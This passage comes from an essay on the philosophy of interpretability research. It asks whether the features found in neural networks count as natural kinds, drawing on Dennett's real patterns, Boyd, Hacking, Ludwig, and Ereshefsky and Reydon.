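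In practice, researchers often use the word "feature" even for categories that don't match the variables a network computes. Suppose a network sorts twenty pictures into red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. A description could use two features (colour and shape), four (one for each class) or twenty (one for each picture). If the network computes colour and shape separately, the two-feature description matches its variables. The four-feature description is still useful, because a researcher who finds that the network treats each class uniformly has only four cases to test. The twenty-feature description may reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly on these pictures, but it doesn't predict what the network will do with a new one.

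Two researchers can both report a "feature" when one has found a variable and the other a memorised example, and these findings lead to very different predictions. Machery worries about this sort of confusion, but researchers don't have to drop the word to avoid it. They could say "variable", "case" or "memorised example" where the difference matters and keep "feature" for general discussion.

### The strong feature hypothesis

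Features could be a natural kind even if networks also contain other things. Some researchers have used the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the bolder claim that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, each of which is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand. If this were true, a complete list of features would fully describe the network, and someone could check the network for safety by going through the list.

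A good deal of evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. Critics of the strong hypothesis, including people who work on sparse autoencoders, object to inferring from this that networks represent everything as directions.

One objection is that a network may use variables that have no meaning outside its computation. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter need not correspond to anything in the input or output. If a direction in a network played this role, a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would probably find no theme. The direction would be a feature in the sense of a variable, but not in the sense that Williams and colleagues use, in which a feature represents something outside the network.

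A feature's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. Researchers studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses found latents that seem to mark whether a noun is singular or plural. But across a whole dataset, many of these latents respond most strongly to something more specific.

The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may choose one move over another because the search found better positions after it. The program stores the position and a value for the move, but it may have no component that represents why the move is better. The reason is tacit in the search as a whole. Some of what a language model knows must be tacit in a similar way, because a feature for Arabic doesn't explain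 how the network recognises Arabic. If every feature were explained by another feature, the explanation would never end, so it must eventually reach parts that help the network recognise Arabic without representing how to do so.

These are good objections to the strong hypothesis, but features could still be a kind. Biologists regard cells as a kind even though much of a bone is mineral and protein outside its cells. The objections do undermine any argument from absence. If a search for a "deception" feature finds nothing, the model might still deceive people, because its tendency to do so could be tacit.

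### The objection that networks are artefacts

Someone might object that networks can't contain natural kinds because people made them. A corkscrew is a corkscrew because somebody made it to pull corks. The philosopher Amie Thomasson has argued that makers' intentions largely determine what kind of thing an artefact is. If so, makers can't be badly mistaken about the kinds of things they make, and scientists have little to discover about those kinds.

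A kind can be man-made without having this problem. Oganesson, element 118, is known only from a few atoms that physicists produced in a laboratory, but it is an element just as gold is, and its decay rate doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

People's intentions also don't determine most of what a trained network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built. Engineers choose the design, the data and the goal of training, but then have to study the finished network to find out how it performs its task. They can be wrong about this for years, as Cammarata thinks he was about the cat and car neuron, and such mistakes are possible only if there is something to discover.

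The reply works better for some features than for others. Engineers do decide how many neurons a layer has, and a researcher who trains a probe to find politeness has chosen the category in advance. Even the network's training serves human purposes, but so does dog breeding. A breeder who selects for long ears doesn't decide which genes will produce them. Similarly, a company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests without knowing which mechanism will produce the refusals.

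A related worry is that a network is a mathematical function, whereas Boyd's kinds depend on causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" for a similar reason. Its objects are artificial and formal, like those of mathematics, but researchers study them by observation and experiment, as physicists study the weather. They can know every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly without knowing why the network generalises as it does. But a network running on a computer is a physical process, and changing an activation changes what happens next. That is enough to support researchers' causal claims, even if the abstract function has no causes or effects.

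### Real patterns

Someone can doubt that features are natural kinds without concluding that they are fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes a middle position on beliefs, which he compares to centres of gravity. An engineer can use a chair's centre of gravity to predict when the chair will tip over, even though nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Dennett contrasts this with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but useless.

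For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, even if the description has exceptions. He illustrates this with pictures of black and white bars, each made of 900 dots, to which a computer program has added different amounts of noise. If the noise changes the colour of a share $p$ of the dots, recording the exceptions takes about $900\,H(p)$ bits, where

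$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it reaches 900, which is no better than listing every dot, and the bars have disappeared.

The same calculation works for a unit in a network. The unit discussed earlier is active on 1,000 of a million image patches, and its description fits 2,000 patches, including 800 of the active ones. Recording where the unit is active takes about 11,400 bits without the description. If we know which patches fit the description, it takes about 4,700 bits, plus the length of the description. So the pattern is real in Dennett's sense, although the unit is inactive on most of the patches that fit.

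Dennett also allows that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that both patterns can be real. On this view, two different dictionaries for the same layer could both describe real patterns.

This makes real patterns rather common, since any data can be divided into pattern and noise in countless ways. Suñé and Martínez propose a stricter criterion, also based on compression, which excludes patterns that someone could ignore without losing information about the data. Another problem is that a real pattern may have little to do with learning. The latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks compress the data well, but the pattern they capture was already in the text.

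A researcher who followed Dennett would report that describing the unit as a dog detector makes the record of its activity 59% shorter, not counting the length of the description itself, instead of saying that the model "has a dog feature". She would also report how much the best rival description shortens the record.

### Doubts about the notion of a natural kind

The problem may instead be the term "natural kind". Ian Hacking argued in 2007 that philosophers had produced so many incompatible accounts of natural kinds that the term no longer picked out a single class of things. David Ludwig reached a similar conclusion in "Letting Go of 'Natural Kind'" (2018), which looks at how different communities classify plants and animals. A classification can avoid being arbitrary in several ways, and Ludwig thinks that once someone has described these separately, the general notion is no longer needed.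 His argument in effect applies Machery's to "natural kind" itself.

Neural networks provide some support for considering the requirements for a natural kind separately, because features can meet one requirement and fail another. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had privileged axes, but almost none of its neurons were interpretable. Llama's representations of weekdays overlap heavily in ordinary text, yet later layers respond as if the boundaries between them were fairly sharp. Asking whether either is a natural kind forces a single answer to several questions.

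On this view, a researcher would drop the word "natural" and report separate results for a latent, such as how well its description predicts new activations, how often it recurs with other random seeds and what happens when someone removes it. But separate results can hide connections between them. The chemical elements are impressive partly because they meet nearly every requirement at once. Gerasimov and colleagues found a modest positive connection between how reliably latents recurred and how much they mattered for the model's predictions. If such connections are common, a single term for units that do well on all the tests would be worth keeping.

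### Judging a classification by its aims

In "Scientific Kinds" (2015), Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon keep the term "natural kind" but change the standard for what counts as one. They object that Boyd's account leaves out groupings that successful sciences use. Some microbiologists, for example, want a stable way to identify bacteria and sort them by overall similarity, without claiming that any mechanism holds each group together.

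Ereshefsky and Reydon therefore evaluate whole classificatory programmes. A programme consists of rules for sorting things, the aims that justify those rules, and the classes that result. Its classes are natural kinds if the rules serve the aims, if observation can show that the classification is wrong, and if the programme keeps producing new successes. An aim alone is not enough, because it would make astrological signs natural kinds.

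The same latent can meet this standard for one purpose and fail it for another. Suppose one team wants to detect insults in messages, and another wants to explain how a model writes its replies. A latent that reliably identifies insults but has no effect on the replies would be useful to the first team but not to the second. Whether a latent meets the standard can also change over time, because a programme that is making progress today may stall.

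The main change would be that reports state the aim and the sorting rule before the results. They should also take account of Joshi and colleagues' warnings about evidence. A good reconstruction shows only that a dictionary describes the activations sparsely, not that its latents are the only correct ones. Predicting when a latent is active doesn't establish its effects, and removing the latent shows its effects only on the tested prompts. The team looking for insults could therefore report how many it caught and how many harmless messages it flagged, and add that it had not tested whether the model uses the latent.
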